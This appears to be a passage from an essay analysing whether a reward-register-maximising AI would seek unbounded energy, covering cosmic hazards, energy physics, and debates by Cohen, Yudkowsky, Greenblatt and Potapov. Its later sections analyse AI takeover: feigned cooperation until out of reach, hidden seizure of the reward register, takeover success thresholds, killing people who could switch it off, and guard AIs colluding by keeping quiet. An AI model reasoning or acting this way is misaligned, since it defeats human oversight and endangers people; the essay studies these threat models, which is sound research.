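Heylighen also argues that the agent couldn't calculate the best plan. By his estimate, even chess has about $10^{88}$ possible sequences of moves, more than the number of particles in the universe, and the real world has no fixed set of moves. The agent would have to rely on rules of thumb, so it would settle for less than the best possible protection. But it might still add any protection it could recognise as useful. A chess program can't examine every possible game either, but it still chooses the better of two moves when it can tell which is better.

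How a limited agent uses a spare power station depends on its rule of thumb. If it builds anything that might help, it will end up with a fortress, possibly one more dangerous than a smaller one. If it changes nothing unless the benefit clearly exceeds the new risks, it will stop adding equipment fairly early, at least near the register. It might still take on projects whose side effects stay far away, such as a machine for deflecting meteorites, which could operate millions of kilometres from the register. A termite treatment, by contrast, has to be applied inside the building.

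## Remote and cosmic threats, and the energy needed to outlast them

How much energy an agent could usefully put into defences against remote threats, such as a machine for deflecting meteorites, depends on how often each threat occurs and whether energy can help against it. The rates below are rough, and those for exploding stars could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

| Danger | Rate or date | What resources can do |
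|---|---|---|
| Cosmic ray flips a stored bit | Once in about 180,000 years for 1,000 unprotected bits | Correct the error on the spot |
| 150-metre asteroid hits Earth | Once in about 20,000 years | Deflect it |
| 10-kilometre asteroid hits Earth | Once in about 100 million years | Deflect it |
| Star explodes within 30 light-years | Once in a few hundred million years | Shield the register or move it |
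| Gamma-ray burst strikes from nearby | Perhaps once in a billion years | Shield the register |
| Brighter Sun dries out the oceans | In about a billion years | Shade the register or move it |
| Sun swells into a red giant | In about five billion years | Leave |
| Protons decay | In no less than $10^{34}$ years, if ever | Replace lost matter for a while |
| Vacuum decay | Probably in more than $10^{100}$ years | Nothing known |
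| Another civilisation attacks | Unknown | Unknown |

### What it takes to keep a 1 in memory

Cosmic rays are fast particles from space. When one hits the atmosphere, it sets off a shower of other particles, any of which can leave enough electric charge in a memory chip to turn a 1 into a 0. IBM researchers estimated in the 1990s that this happened about once a month in 256 megabytes of memory. The table's figure for 1,000 bits is based on that estimate, although modern chips vary widely.

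Error-correcting memory stores extra bits that let the computer work out which bit has changed. The simplest kind keeps three copies of every bit, takes the majority value and rewrites the odd one out. An error gets through only if two copies of the same bit flip between checks. With daily checks and independent flips, a 1,000-bit register would go wrong about once in $4 \times 10^{15}$ years. Checking every second would make that interval 86,400 times longer. One particle can upset several neighbouring cells, so the copies must be some distance apart.

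Heat can flip a bit too. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) gives the chance as proportional to $e^{-E_b/kT}$, where $E_b$ is the energy barrier between a 0 and a 1, $T$ is the temperature and $k$ is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. If heat jostles the memory cell a billion times a second, the bit lasts about seven years on average with a barrier of $40kT$, and about $2 \times 10^{18}$ years with a barrier of $80kT$. The agent could get that improvement by building a slightly bigger cell once.

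Rewriting the register takes some energy. Landauer's limit is the least energy a computer must give off as heat when it erases one bit:

$$E = kT \ln 2,$$

or about $2.9 \times 10^{-21}$ joules at 300 K, which is roughly room temperature. If the computer erases and rewrites all 1,000 bits every second, the minimum is about $9 \times 10^{-11}$ joules a year. A register that had started at the Big Bang would have used 1.25 joules by now, enough to lift an apple by about a metre. Even this is too high, because the limit applies only where the computer destroys information. An agent that knows the register should read 1 destroys information only when it discards an error. Today's memory chips are far less efficient, but at ten picojoules per bit a year of rewriting would still take only a third of a joule.

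At one kilowatt, the computer that does the agent's planning uses about $3 \times 10^{10}$ joules a year, or $3.5 \times 10^{20}$ times the register's minimum. A large chip factory, which the agent might need for spare parts, draws around 100 megawatts, as much as 100,000 such computers.

Both could still run for a very long time on modest amounts of fuel. In *Eternity in six hours* (2013), Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that nuclear fusion turns about 0.375% of the fuel's mass into energy. Ignoring losses, one kilogram would then run the planning computer for about 10,700 years, and 9.4 million tonnes would run it for $10^{14}$ years. By then even the longest-lived stars will have gone cold, according to the physicist Freeman Dyson in *Time without end* (1979). Earth's oceans hold about five million times that mass of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen with a similar yield. Running the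 chip factory for as long would take about 2% of the oceans' deuterium. So if the agent does gather resources without limit, the register's needs are a poor explanation, at least over the lifetime of the stars.

### Asteroids and comets

The agent would deflect an asteroid by slightly changing the asteroid's speed years in advance, so that it crossed Earth's path a little early or late. NASA tested this in September 2022 with the DART spacecraft. Scientific American's *NASA changed an asteroid's orbital path around the sun* gives the spacecraft's mass as 570 kilograms and its speed as about 22,530 kilometres per hour. DART hit Dimorphos, a body about 150 metres wide that circles a larger asteroid, Didymos, and shortened each orbit by about 33 minutes, according to Engadget's report on the mission.

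The collision also changed the pair's path around the Sun. *Direct detection of an asteroid's heliocentric deflection* reports the first measurement of such a change caused by people, at 11.7 ± 1.3 micrometres per second. At that rate, about 370 metres a year, the pair would take some 17,000 years to shift by the radius of the Earth. DART was far too small to push a body as heavy as Didymos out of the way at short notice, but it showed that the method works.

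DART's mass and speed gave it about $1.1 \times 10^{10}$ joules of kinetic energy, enough to run the one-kilowatt computer for four months. The rocket that launched DART burned fuel containing roughly 600 times as much energy.

Suppose a 10-kilometre asteroid is ten years away from hitting Earth. The agent has to move it by at least Earth's radius, which means changing its speed by about 2 centimetres per second. An impactor as fast as DART would need a mass of about four million tonnes and would carry $8 \times 10^{16}$ joules, the energy humanity uses in 70 minutes. If launching it took 600 times that energy, the project would use about a month of humanity's energy. With a thousand years of warning, it would use about seven hours' worth, because a smaller push would have longer to take effect.

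The month's worth of energy averages about 16 kilowatts over the 100 million years between such impacts. The agent would also need telescopes and the ability to deliver the energy at short notice, but it would not need the output of a planet.

The agent could always prepare for something bigger. A 100-kilometre comet of the same density would take a thousand times as much energy. If the agent had only ten years to deliver it, that would be 80 years of humanity's present supply, which is a reason to have more power than humanity has now. With a thousand years of warning, ten months of that supply would be enough. Better telescopes would therefore greatly reduce the energy needed, and the solar system contains a limited number of large bodies to track. New ones occasionally arrive from other stars, so the agent would have to keep watching.

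Smaller asteroids strike more often but have to land near the register to threaten it. If a 150-metre asteroid destroys everything within 50 kilometres, the chance that one destroys a particular bunker is a little under one in a billion per year. A 10-kilometre asteroid is the greater danger because it could wreck the factories the agent depends on even if the bunker survived. The chance of such a strike is about one in 100 million per year, or 1% over a million years, which is ten thousand times the risk in Cohen's comet example. An undefended agent would therefore gain more from its first deflection system than he supposed.

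The agent would also need practice deflecting asteroids, and it could test its methods on harmless ones first. *First Images Reveal Results of NASA's Asteroid-Smashing Mission* (Greenwood, 2026) describes the first detailed pictures of Dimorphos from the European Space Agency's Hera spacecraft, which sent them back in November 2026. NASA's DART spacecraft had flattened one whole face of the asteroid into a crater and left it tumbling, and hundreds of previously unknown boulders were orbiting Dimorphos and its companion, Didymos. An agent that hit a loosely packed asteroid too hard might have to deal with the pieces.

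### Exploding stars and a brightening Sun

There is no known way to stop a distant star from exploding, so the agent would have to withstand the explosion or be far enough away. A supernova within about 30 light-years would do much of its damage by destroying ozone in the upper atmosphere, which would seriously harm living things but have little effect on an underground computer. No star that close is about to explode. The agent could list the massive stars nearby and check them every few thousand years.

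Gamma-ray bursts are narrow beams of radiation from collapsing or colliding stars. They travel at the speed of light, so they give no warning and any shield has to be in place beforehand. Half a metre of rock stops roughly nine-tenths of the gamma rays that reach it, so 20 metres would cut them by a factor of about $10^{40}$. Another metre would add almost no protection. The agent would have to dig the shelter only once, and the rock would need no power.

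The Sun is different because the timing of the threat is fairly predictable. It brightens by about 10% every billion years, and long before it swells into a red giant it will make Earth's surface too hot for liquid water. The agent could put a sunshade in space or move further out. Pushing a 1,000-tonne machine to 20 kilometres per second takes about $2 \times 10^{14}$ joules before losses, which is about as much energy as humanity uses in ten seconds. At that speed it would travel the distance to the nearest star in a little over 60,000 years, well within the billion years available. It would have to bring its own fuel, since there is almost no sunlight between the stars.

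Protecting resources can also use them up. Sandberg and colleagues consider a civilisation that wants to keep its galaxy from colliding with another, because collisions throw gas and stars into empty space. Even with a perfect engine, changing a galaxy's course would consume about 3.5% of its mass. More than 95% of that mass is dark matter, which may be useless as fuel, so the attempt could consume practically all the galaxy's ordinary matter. An agent with only one register to protect would have even less reason to try, because stars are so far apart that most would pass through the collision without hitting anything.

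### Dangers that resources cannot remove

Physicists do not know whether empty space is in its lowest possible energy state. If it isn't, a bubble of lower-energy space could appear somewhere and expand at almost the speed of light, destroying everything it reached, shielded or not. Calculations based on the known particles mostly put the expected wait for this event, called vacuum decay, at more than $10^{100}$ years, though an undiscovered particle could change the answer.

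Vacuum decay, like a shared failure of power supplies, limits how long the register can be expected to last, but a limit of $10^{100}$ years is too distant to give the agent a practical reason to stop working on asteroids. An agent that accepted copies in place of the original might even avoid this limit by placing them in regions far enough apart. Because the expansion of space is accelerating, such regions separate too fast for light, or a bubble of decayed vacuum, to cross between them, so a single bubble could not destroy every copy.

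Proton decay is slower and less sudden. Protons are part of every atom, and some theories predict that they eventually break down into lighter particles. Nobody has seen it happen, and Sandberg and colleagues give a minimum lifetime of $10^{34}$ years. If they do decay, the agent can't slow the process down, but it can replace lost atoms from a stockpile, which decays at the same rate. A stockpile of mass $M$ can maintain a machine of mass $m$ for a time

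$$t = \tau \ln\frac{M}{m},$$

where $\tau$ is the average lifetime of a proton. Doubling the stockpile adds $0.69\,\tau$, or at least $7 \times 10^{33}$ years, however large the stockpile already is. All the stars in a large supercluster of galaxies would maintain a one-tonne machine for about 98 proton lifetimes.

Each doubling takes twice as much matter as the last and adds the same number of years, but that number is so large that an agent valuing every future year equally would always want the next doubling. For an agent that noticeably discounts the future, reward that far away is worth almost nothing.

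### Other civilisations

An opponent, unlike an asteroid, might get stronger when the agent improves its defences. If other civilisations exist and might attack, the agent can't calculate a sufficient defence from the laws of physics alone. It also can't tell how likely such an attack is. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) finds that, once scientific uncertainties are treated properly, it is not at all unlikely that humanity is alone in the Milky Way, or even in the observable universe. The danger from other civilisations could therefore be zero.

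If alien civilizations pose any risk, it could come from very far away. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that probes travelling at half the speed of light could have reached Earth from more than 2.5 million galaxies if they had set out two billion years ago. An agent that took this risk seriously might want to occupy other star systems before anyone else did.

Armstrong and Sandberg also work out what that would take. Their plan starts with solar collectors built from the planet Mercury. The first collectors provide power to mine material for more, so their number grows exponentially, and the work takes about 31 years. The collectors then power launchers that send self-copying machines to other galaxies. In the version that needs the most energy, two fusion-powered probes leave for each of 762 million galaxies at 80% of the speed of light. Each probe weighs 15 tonnes, almost all of it for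 slowing down, and delivers a 30-gram machine that builds everything else on arrival.

Together the probes would carry $1.37 \times 10^{30}$ joules. After losses, launching them would take six hours of the Sun's output, or about 13 billion years of humanity's present energy use. The result depends heavily on the machine weighing only 30 grams, and nobody knows how to build such a machine. If each machine weighed 500 tonnes, as in a detailed design from 1980, the launches would take between 754 and 11,400 years of the Sun's output, depending on the type of rocket.

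Most of this expansion would be useless to an agent with only one register to protect. A probe a billion light-years away can't help repair the register, and it might produce a rival. The probes could send matter home, but Sandberg and colleagues estimate that the journeys and the expansion of space would leave only 7.7% of the matter within reach. That would still multiply the mass of the home supercluster by about 2,700 in the ideal case, or by about 27 if gas and dark matter could not power the trip.

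The expansion of space also protects the agent, without any effort on its part, by widening the gaps between clusters of galaxies, which Sandberg and colleagues compare to moats. After roughly 120 billion years, typical clusters will be out of one another's reach. The agent could have reason to fear distant civilisations until then, but afterwards only those in its own cluster could reach it.

### Whether a machine could run for ever

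An agent that had dealt with all these dangers would still need energy. Dyson argued in 1979 that a finite supply of it might last forever. He assumed that a living thing, or a computer that works like one, could adapt to colder surroundings by running more slowly. At half the temperature, it would do half as much per year and use a quarter of the power, so each thought would take half the energy.

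Slowing down is not enough by itself, because a cold object radiates heat very poorly and there is a temperature below which it could no longer get rid of its own waste heat. Dyson's solution was hibernation. The creature would work for a while, then sleep while its radiator went on cooling. In his example, temperature and the share of time spent awake both fall in proportion to $t^{-3/8}$, where $t$ is the age of the universe. The total amount of thinking is then proportional to

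$$\int t^{-3/8}\,t^{-3/8}\,dt = 4\,t^{1/4} + \text{constant},$$

which grows without limit. The total energy is proportional to the integral of $t^{-9/8}$, which stays finite. By his estimate, a society as complex as humanity could live for ever on about as much energy as the Sun radiates in eight hours.

A reward-maximiser could use the same method. If it counts steps of its program, it loses nothing by sleeping between them, provided it wakes. If it counts years at maximum reward, the register must keep holding a 1 while the rest of the machine sleeps, and the program must count those years. In either case, it could not respond to an asteroid until it woke.

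Krauss and Starkman (2000), in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, argue that the plan fails. Astronomers had by then found that the universe's expansion is speeding up, which implies a faint background radiation with a constant temperature. Nothing can cool below that temperature without a refrigerator, which uses energy. Each moment of thought would therefore need at least a fixed amount of energy, and a finite store would run out. They also argue that no civilisation can collect an infinite amount of energy, whatever the shape of the universe.

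Hibernation also needs an alarm clock, and Krauss and Starkman point out that every alarm clock eventually breaks. A sleeping agent could not repair it. Dyson calculated that over about $10^{65}$ years, the atoms in a rock rearrange themselves so often that the rock flows like a liquid, so the agent would have to keep remaking the walls of its bunker and the parts of its clock.

*The Beginning and the End* (2013) recounts Dyson's later reply that the central idea might still work with analog computers, which store values as continuous quantities rather than separate digits. Krauss and Starkman leave a smaller gap themselves, because their argument about memory applies only to things that have to erase old information to make room for new. They exempt a machine that endlessly reshuffles the same data, but do not consider it alive. A register that always reads 1 comes close to this exception,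 but an agent that watches for threats has to take in new information and eventually erase it. If the agent stopped watching to save energy, it could not respond when something broke.

Krauss and Starkman expect these limits to matter only after $10^{50}$ to $10^{100}$ years. Their objection rules out an infinite number of rewards, but the agent could still want a larger finite number.

#### Saving energy for a colder universe

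Landauer's limit is proportional to temperature, so a joule can erase more bits when the surroundings are colder. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that the universe will reach its final temperature of about $2.7 \times 10^{-30}$ K in 1.4 trillion years, when each joule could power about $10^{30}$ times as much irreversible computing as today. They suggest that advanced civilisations might gather resources early and then sleep until the universe has cooled. The mass of the Earth, saved until then, could power more computing than the whole observable universe could now.

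An agent that followed this plan would resemble both the fortress and the hidden device, since it would gather a lot of resources and then do almost nothing for a trillion years. Whether it would choose this plan depends on how it discounts reward. Discounting by the calendar year would make rewards after such a long wait worthless, but an agent that discounts only by its own steps could switch itself off for that time and lose nothing.

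The agent also has to survive the wait. Suppose energy is all that limits the number of steps, and the agent could use it quickly after the wait. The gain of $10^{30}$ would outweigh the danger only if the yearly hazard stayed below about one in 20 billion. An undefended register on Earth faces about 200 times that hazard from large asteroids alone. Assuming that the agent could use the energy quickly is also too generous, because extremely cold machines shed heat very slowly. In the most extreme case that Sandberg and colleagues describe, a civilisation the size of a supercluster has to pause for $10^{17}$ years after erasing a single bit.

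In a comment on the proposal, Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) reply that there is no reason to wait yet. A computer that erases a bit has to put the resulting disorder somewhere. The original argument depends on the disorder going into the background radiation of space, but it could go into other matter instead. For example, an engine running between a hot object and a cold one can power the erasing and leave the disorder in the colder object, until both reach the same temperature. The engine can erase the same number of bits whether it runs today or in a trillion years.

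Waiting therefore helps only after a civilisation controls all the matter it can reach and has used up every such difference. Bennett and colleagues conclude that, until then, the cooling of the universe is an extra reason to take control of as much matter as possible, even matter that seems useless. Even an empty box has some value, because the radiation trapped inside it stays warm while the universe outside cools.

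This is the strongest physical argument that an agent would never stop expanding, but it depends on the agent wanting as much computing as possible. If the agent measures its reward in computing steps, it has a use for every star, because more matter means more steps. An agent that measures its reward in years needs only enough computing to keep the register safe, and could run at the same slow pace however much matter it owned.

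### How far ahead the agent would have to look

Ending the danger from 10-kilometre asteroids is worth about 52 minutes of maximum reward to an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 per year, and about 9,900 years to one with a factor of 0.999999. Saklakov's formula implies that an agent should give up one year of reward to build the system only if its effective horizon is longer than about 10,000 years. For a danger of one in a billion per year, such as a gamma-ray burst, the horizon would have to be longer than about 32,000 years.

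Even a patient agent has little reason to hurry to protect itself from the Sun. With a discount factor of 0.99 per year, giving up a year of reward to escape a certain disaster becomes worthwhile only about 460 years beforehand. The agent could ignore the problem for most of the next billion years and still have time to move.

Fuel matters over longer periods. With a yearly discount factor of 0.999999, all the reward more than 20 million years away is worth about 18 hours of reward today. Less than two tonnes of fusion fuel would run a one-kilowatt computer for that long, so a larger stockpile could add at most the equivalent of 18 hours of reward today. The agent would still have to replace the fuel it burned. An agent that did not discount at all would want to run for as long as matter lasts. Running the same computer for $10^{34}$ years would take fusion fuel with about half the mass of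 the Sun.

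## Whether the agent and humans would need the same resources

A one-kilowatt computer with two tonnes of fusion fuel would hardly compete with humans for resources. Cohen and Hutter expect the agent to seek far more, and in The Conversation they conclude that it would leave "no energy available for us to survive". On Hear This Idea, Cohen gives the energy for growing food as an example of what people would lose.

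An agent could harm people by taking what they need, such as farmland, power stations, metals and factories. Even without taking these, it could ruin the climate by giving off too much heat or blocking too much sunlight. Competition for factories could begin with the agent's first order for computer chips, but heat and shade become dangerous only once its industry is far larger than humanity's.

### From a human body to the Sun

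The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026) puts the world's energy supply in 2025 at just over 600 exajoules, an average of about $1.9 \times 10^{13}$ watts. The International Astronomical Union's *Resolution B3 on recommended nominal conversion constants* (2015) sets standard values of $3.828 \times 10^{26}$ watts for the Sun's output and 1,361 watts per square metre for sunlight at Earth's distance. Multiplying the second figure by the area of Earth's disc gives $1.74 \times 10^{17}$ watts of sunlight reaching Earth, almost the same as the $1.75 \times 10^{17}$ in the Australian Bureau of Meteorology's *The Solar Constant*.

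| Use or source | Power in watts | Compared with the world's energy supply |
|---|---|---|
| One large chip factory | $10^{8}$ | 1/190,000 |
| Eight billion human bodies | $8 \times 10^{11}$ | 1/24 |
| World energy supply, 2025 | $1.9 \times 10^{13}$ | 1 |
| Sunlight reaching Earth | $1.74 \times 10^{17}$ | 9,200 times |
| The Sun's whole output | $3.83 \times 10^{26}$ | 20 trillion times |

The figure for human bodies assumes 100 watts each and comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2024 article for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. Growing food takes far more energy than eating it provides, because crops store only about 1% of the light that falls on them. Cropland covers roughly 3% of Earth's surface and receives well over a hundred times as much energy from sunlight as people get from all their fuels and power stations.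 Food is therefore by far people's largest use of energy, which makes it a good example for Cohen.

An agent with limited needs would not threaten that supply. With 1% of the world's energy, it could run about 1,900 large chip factories, and people would face higher prices but not famine. It would probably run short of specialised equipment long before energy. People might then have to wait years for new computers, which would be a serious nuisance but would not leave them without food. The claim that people would starve holds only if the agent keeps taking more.

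### Heat and shade

Earth's temperature stays fairly steady as long as the planet sends as much energy into space as it receives from the Sun. According to NASA Earth Observatory's *Incoming Sunlight*, sunlight delivers an average of about 340 watts per square metre to the top of the atmosphere, and any change in the energy coming in or going out must warm or cool the planet.

Nearly all the energy machines use ends up as heat. Today that heat amounts to about 0.04 watts per square metre, too little to matter for the planet as a whole. If an agent used 64 times as much energy as humanity does now, its machines would add about 2.4 watts per square metre, or 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs. By the usual estimates, that would eventually warm the planet by about 2°C.

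*Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) calculates that if a civilisation's energy use grows by about 1% a year, an Earth-like planet stops being habitable within roughly 1,000 years, whether the energy comes from its star or from fuels on the planet. At that rate, humanity's energy use would equal all the sunlight reaching Earth in about 920 years. An agent's industry might grow much faster. If its energy use started at humanity's present level and doubled every year, it would warm the planet by those 2°C after six years and equal the sunlight after thirteen.

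The agent would have some reason to keep Earth cool, because machines are harder to cool in hot surroundings. But computer chips can run at 80°C, while very humid air at 35°C can kill a person within hours. A temperature limit that suited the agent could therefore be much too high for people.

Shade becomes a problem if the agent builds collectors around the Sun, as in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, which starts by taking Mercury apart. If the collectors were spread evenly and caught 1% of the Sun's light, Earth would get 1% less and would eventually cool by about 2°C. But those collectors would supply $3.8 \times 10^{24}$ watts, about three billion times the power that machines could use on Earth before warming it by 2°C. An agent that moved its industry into space could therefore grow far larger before it did the same damage. Exponential growth would leave little time after that, though,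 because going from 1% of the Sun's light to all of it takes fewer than seven doublings.

An agent could in principle balance the heat that warms the planet against the shade that cools it. The temperature might then stay comfortable, but crops would still go without light.

### The price of leaving Earth in sunlight

Earth receives only one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output, so an agent that surrounded the Sun with collectors could leave a gap for Earth and lose very little energy. Some enthusiasts for rapid AI development conclude that superintelligences would leave the planet alone, because the rest of the solar system has far more resources.

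Yudkowsky's MIRI essay disputes this argument. It compares the agent to Bernard Arnault, whose fortune is about $170 billion. The share of the Sun's output that reaches Earth is equivalent to about $77 of that fortune, and Arnault will not give someone $77 merely because he is rich. Yudkowsky thinks a powerful mind would not give up even a tiny part of its resources for a goal it doesn't have. This fits Cohen and Hutter's premise that more energy can always reduce the risk to the agent's reward. If that premise holds, Earth's sunlight can reduce the risk too, and the agent has no reason to leave it for humans.

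Yudkowsky acknowledges that this assumes some AI will go on to use all the sunlight, when it could have used a few gigawatts and stopped. He gives two reasons to expect it. The first is that a company whose AI escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody would call it a failure and build another. That may be right, but it is a prediction about the next AI, and the one in the woods would still be harmless. The second is that he expects training to produce AIs whose goals have many parts, at least one of which the AI could always satisfy slightly better with "one more erg of energy" (an erg is a ten-millionth of a joule). An agent with a single capped register has only one candidate for such a goal, which is protecting the register, and the dispute is about whether that goal is limitless.

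Sparing Earth could require the agent to give up more than one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. The Sun is much wider than Earth, so for people to see the whole solar disc, collectors at Mercury's distance would have to leave open about one part in 73,000 of the surface around the Sun. Most of the light passing through that gap would miss Earth, and the agent would lose that light unless it put more collectors further out. The gap would also have to follow Earth around its orbit, so an indifferent agent would not keep it open by accident.

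Even so, the sunlight is worth very little to the agent. If doubling its energy halves the hazard, and it expects its register to last a billion years, Earth's share of the sunlight would add about five and a half months. If taking that light carried even a one-in-two-billion chance of losing the register, the agent would do better not to take it. By the same calculation, if leaving people alive carried that much extra risk, the agent would do better to kill them, even if it had no use for the light. The sunlight could change the agent's decision only if killing people and leaving them alive were almost exactly equally safe. An agent like this would be much more likely to kill people because they might threaten the register than because it wanted the energy.

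All of this applies to an agent that already has most of the Sun's output. Until then, Earth is a large part of its resources. For an agent with $10^{18}$ watts of collectors in space, Earth's sunlight would make up about 15% of the total available, and for one with no collectors it would be nearly everything. Earth also has the only working mines, power stations and chip factories, so the agent has a reason to use Earth first, but not necessarily to use it up. A large methane rocket burns roughly $5 \times 10^{11}$ joules of fuel for each tonne it lifts into orbit, so launching 10,000 tonnes of equipment would take about as much energy as humanity uses in five minutes, though making the equipment would be harder.

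### Reasons an AI might have to spare people

Several people replied to Yudkowsky that an AI might have some small reason to keep people alive, and that this would be enough. A commenter on *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* complained that Yudkowsky had ignored the best version of this reply, AI researcher Paul Christiano's argument that superintelligences might care a little about what happens to people. The commenter also pointed out that Arnault has given millions to charity. Yudkowsky's defenders answered that the essay addresses only the argument from the size of the solar system, and that an AI that cared about people would be a different case.

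In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt expects that keeping people alive would slow an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and almost certainly by less than a year. The AI would give up well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. Preserving Earth itself would take more resources than keeping people in shelters, but probably still less than a billionth. Scanning people's brains and running them as software might take only a trillionth.

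Greenblatt puts the chance that a takeover by misaligned AIs would kill everyone at about 25%, and expects a takeover to kill about half of all people on average. These are rough guesses, and he describes the notes as low-effort. He thinks an AI is about 85% likely to have some small motive to spare people, while a reader who followed the same reasoning put the chance that it would care even slightly at no more than 10–15%.

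An agent that values only its reward register, by definition, does not care about people for their own sake. Greenblatt also expects everyone to die, probably as a by-product of industry, if an AI has all the power, does not care about people and has no outside incentive to keep them alive. Christiano's reply therefore matters only if real AIs want something besides their reward.

A little concern for humans might not help them much. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay argued that an AI might care enough to pay a dollar for a person's survival, but that air and food would cost far more than that if other machines were taking Earth apart. Greenblatt likewise notes that an AI with very weak concern might boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter.

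His estimate of the loss from delay is more useful for this agent. An AI that wants as much industry as possible loses something whenever it slows down. An agent whose register already reads 1 loses no reward by waiting, and only goes a little longer without its full defences. If its main remaining danger is a 10-kilometre asteroid, at one chance in 100 million per year, another month adds a risk of about one in 1.2 billion. That risk is roughly twice the share of the Sun's output that reaches Earth, so the agent would need only a very small reason to wait.

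#### Trade and payment

Trade might give the agent a reason to leave humans their resources. Economists have long known that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example of two countries that make hot dogs and buns, trade saves the more productive country one hour of work in 26 and the less productive one five in 50. But the calculation assumes that both countries continue to exist, and it doesn't compare trade with taking the other country's land. The possibility of gains from trade also didn't protect horses once people had cars.

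Anyone who worked for the agent would face the same problem. Each person needs about 2,000 square metres of cropland. Solar panels on that land could supply tens of kilowatts of electricity, so the agent would keep a human worker only if that person did more for the register than machines could do with the electricity. People could easily be worth keeping while the agent still depends on them for chips and repairs, but almost certainly not once its own factories can make everything it needs.

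Someone else might offer the agent something in return for sparing people. Greenblatt's candidates include aliens the AI eventually meets and distant beings it could never communicate with. This agent would value an offer only if it affected the register. A neighbour's promise not to attack could be valuable because it would make the register safer, but a promise to build something wonderful in another galaxy would be worthless to the agent.

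One commenter on the essay argued that sparing people would take few resources and would show other superintelligences that the AI could be trusted. The commenter compared people to an inherited work of art that costs a dollar a year to store and that someone might one day buy. This argument does apply to an agent that cares only about its register, because a hostile civilisation is one of the few dangers that better engineering might not remove. But it is far from certain that other superintelligences would be persuaded, since they might reasonably think that they could learn little about how an agent would treat an equal from how it treats people who can't hurt it.

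Greenblatt also mentions simulations. The agent might suspect that it was in a simulation whose operators wanted to see how it treated its makers. Even this agent would have to take such operators seriously, because they could set the register to 0. But it would also have to consider operators who wanted people to die. Another commenter compared the argument to Pascal's wager, and said that it needs some reason to think that operators who want people to survive are more common. Sparing people would take so little sunlight that even a tiny difference in probability could matter, but nobody has shown which kind of operator is more likely.

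The most relevant reply for this agent may be that taking people apart for their atoms might not be worth the risk. A commenter argued that people would fight hard to prevent it, that other AIs might come to fear the attacker, and that the same materials are plentiful elsewhere. A rational AI would weigh those drawbacks against the small benefit. Another commenter thought Yudkowsky would answer that an advanced AI could kill everyone with tiny machines before anyone fought back. If so, resistance would do the agent little harm. But an agent that values safety above all would still have to be extraordinarily sure that the plan would work, and weigh the risk of failure against the danger from people who might switch it off or build a rival.

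### Leaving Earth instead of fighting for it

Potapov (2026), in *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy*, argues that the usual choice between obeying people and overthrowing them omits a third option, in which an AI cooperates while it builds up industry beyond Earth and gradually stops depending on anything people control. At first it would import precision parts from Earth and get bulk materials locally, and later it would make more and more of the parts itself. Potapov's example is Mars, which has carbon, hydrogen, oxygen, metals and probably nuclear fuel, though he doesn't claim it would be the best place.

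Potapov builds on Saklakov's model of takeover, in which the risk of shutdown stays fixed as long as the AI obeys. In Potapov's version, the risk falls as the AI moves its computers and factories out of reach. An early war would also do the AI more harm, because it would cut off supplies from Earth when the AI needed them most. So an AI that cared about the distant future might have more reason to cooperate at first.

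Potapov doesn't quantify the effect, but Saklakov's formula gives a rough estimate. With a discount factor of 0.99 per year and a 1% risk of shutdown every year indefinitely, the AI needs about a 51% chance of winning to justify a takeover. If it expects the risk to end after 20 years, it needs at least an 84% chance.

An agent could follow this plan only if it hid the seizure of its register or delayed the seizure until humans could no longer reach the agent. Waiting might not reduce its reward much. If it earned 0.9 a year for honest work until then, a takeover would still need about an 83% chance of success to be worth attempting. The agent could then stop cooperating and seize its reward where nobody could stop it.

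Potapov says the incentive to tamper with reward remains, and that controlling the reward signal becomes more important in space, where long missions need machines that work with less supervision. He also accepts that neither humans nor the AI can easily prove they will keep their promises. People who feared a later takeover might shut the AI down while they still could, which would give it a reason to act first.

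The register could also tie an agent to Earth. An agent that accepted a copy could send one to Mars and lose little if the rocket exploded, but an agent that cared about one original memory cell would have to put that cell on the rocket or leave it on Earth. If one launch in a hundred failed, the trip would be as dangerous as one year under the 1% shutdown risk, and well worth taking. For an agent that had already hidden its register and cut the risk to one in a million per year, the same trip would be as dangerous as 10,000 years of staying put. Such an agent might move its factories into space and still insist on controlling a small part of Earth.

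Potapov argues that once an AI no longer needed people, it would have less reason to turn on them, since they could no longer switch it off and it would not need Earth's factories. This is persuasive for an agent with limited needs. It is less reassuring for one that wants all the energy it can get, because a large industry in space would give it less reason to take farmland but make it much better able to block the Sun.

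### A comet defence for more than one agent

Cohen argued on Hear This Idea that evenly matched AIs would share defences, such as one against comets, and leave people out. He was answering the suggestion that having several powerful AIs might protect people, since each would want to stop the others from taking everything.

Sharing is especially easy in that case because deflecting an asteroid protects everyone. Defending against 10-kilometre asteroids takes an average of 16 kilowatts. Two agents could contribute eight kilowatts each, or a thousand could contribute 16 watts each, without any of them being less safe.

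Fuel is different, since a joule that one agent burns is no longer available to the other. Still, two evenly matched agents would do better to divide it. If they fought, each would have an even chance of getting all of it or none. On average that gives no more running time than sharing, and the war would use up some of the fuel. An agent with a 90% chance of winning might choose differently, because it could expect about 1.8 times as much fuel from a war that used little fuel as from an equal split. Cohen's argument is about agents that can't get such an advantage over each other.

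The comet defence would also protect people, at least while they lived on the same planet as the agent. But people want energy for other things too, and they may want the register back. They care what number it holds because they set it up to measure whether the machine was doing its job, while another agent would have no reason to care. Two agents can therefore make a deal that fully satisfies both of them and gives people nothing.

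Cohen applies the same reasoning to AIs that people use as guards. Suppose a very advanced agent tells these guards that it will create a helper, which will take over the world and keep all their registers at the maximum forever. He sees no reason for the guards to refuse, and they would only have to keep quiet.

The guards would have to believe the offer, however. Once the advanced agent had won, it could switch them off, and they could not stop it. The promise would be easy to keep, since keeping a 1 in a few extra memory cells would take almost no resources. But a guard that could still act might be a threat, and the advanced agent might not want to take the risk. A guard with a safe and steady reward from people could reasonably prefer to report the offer.

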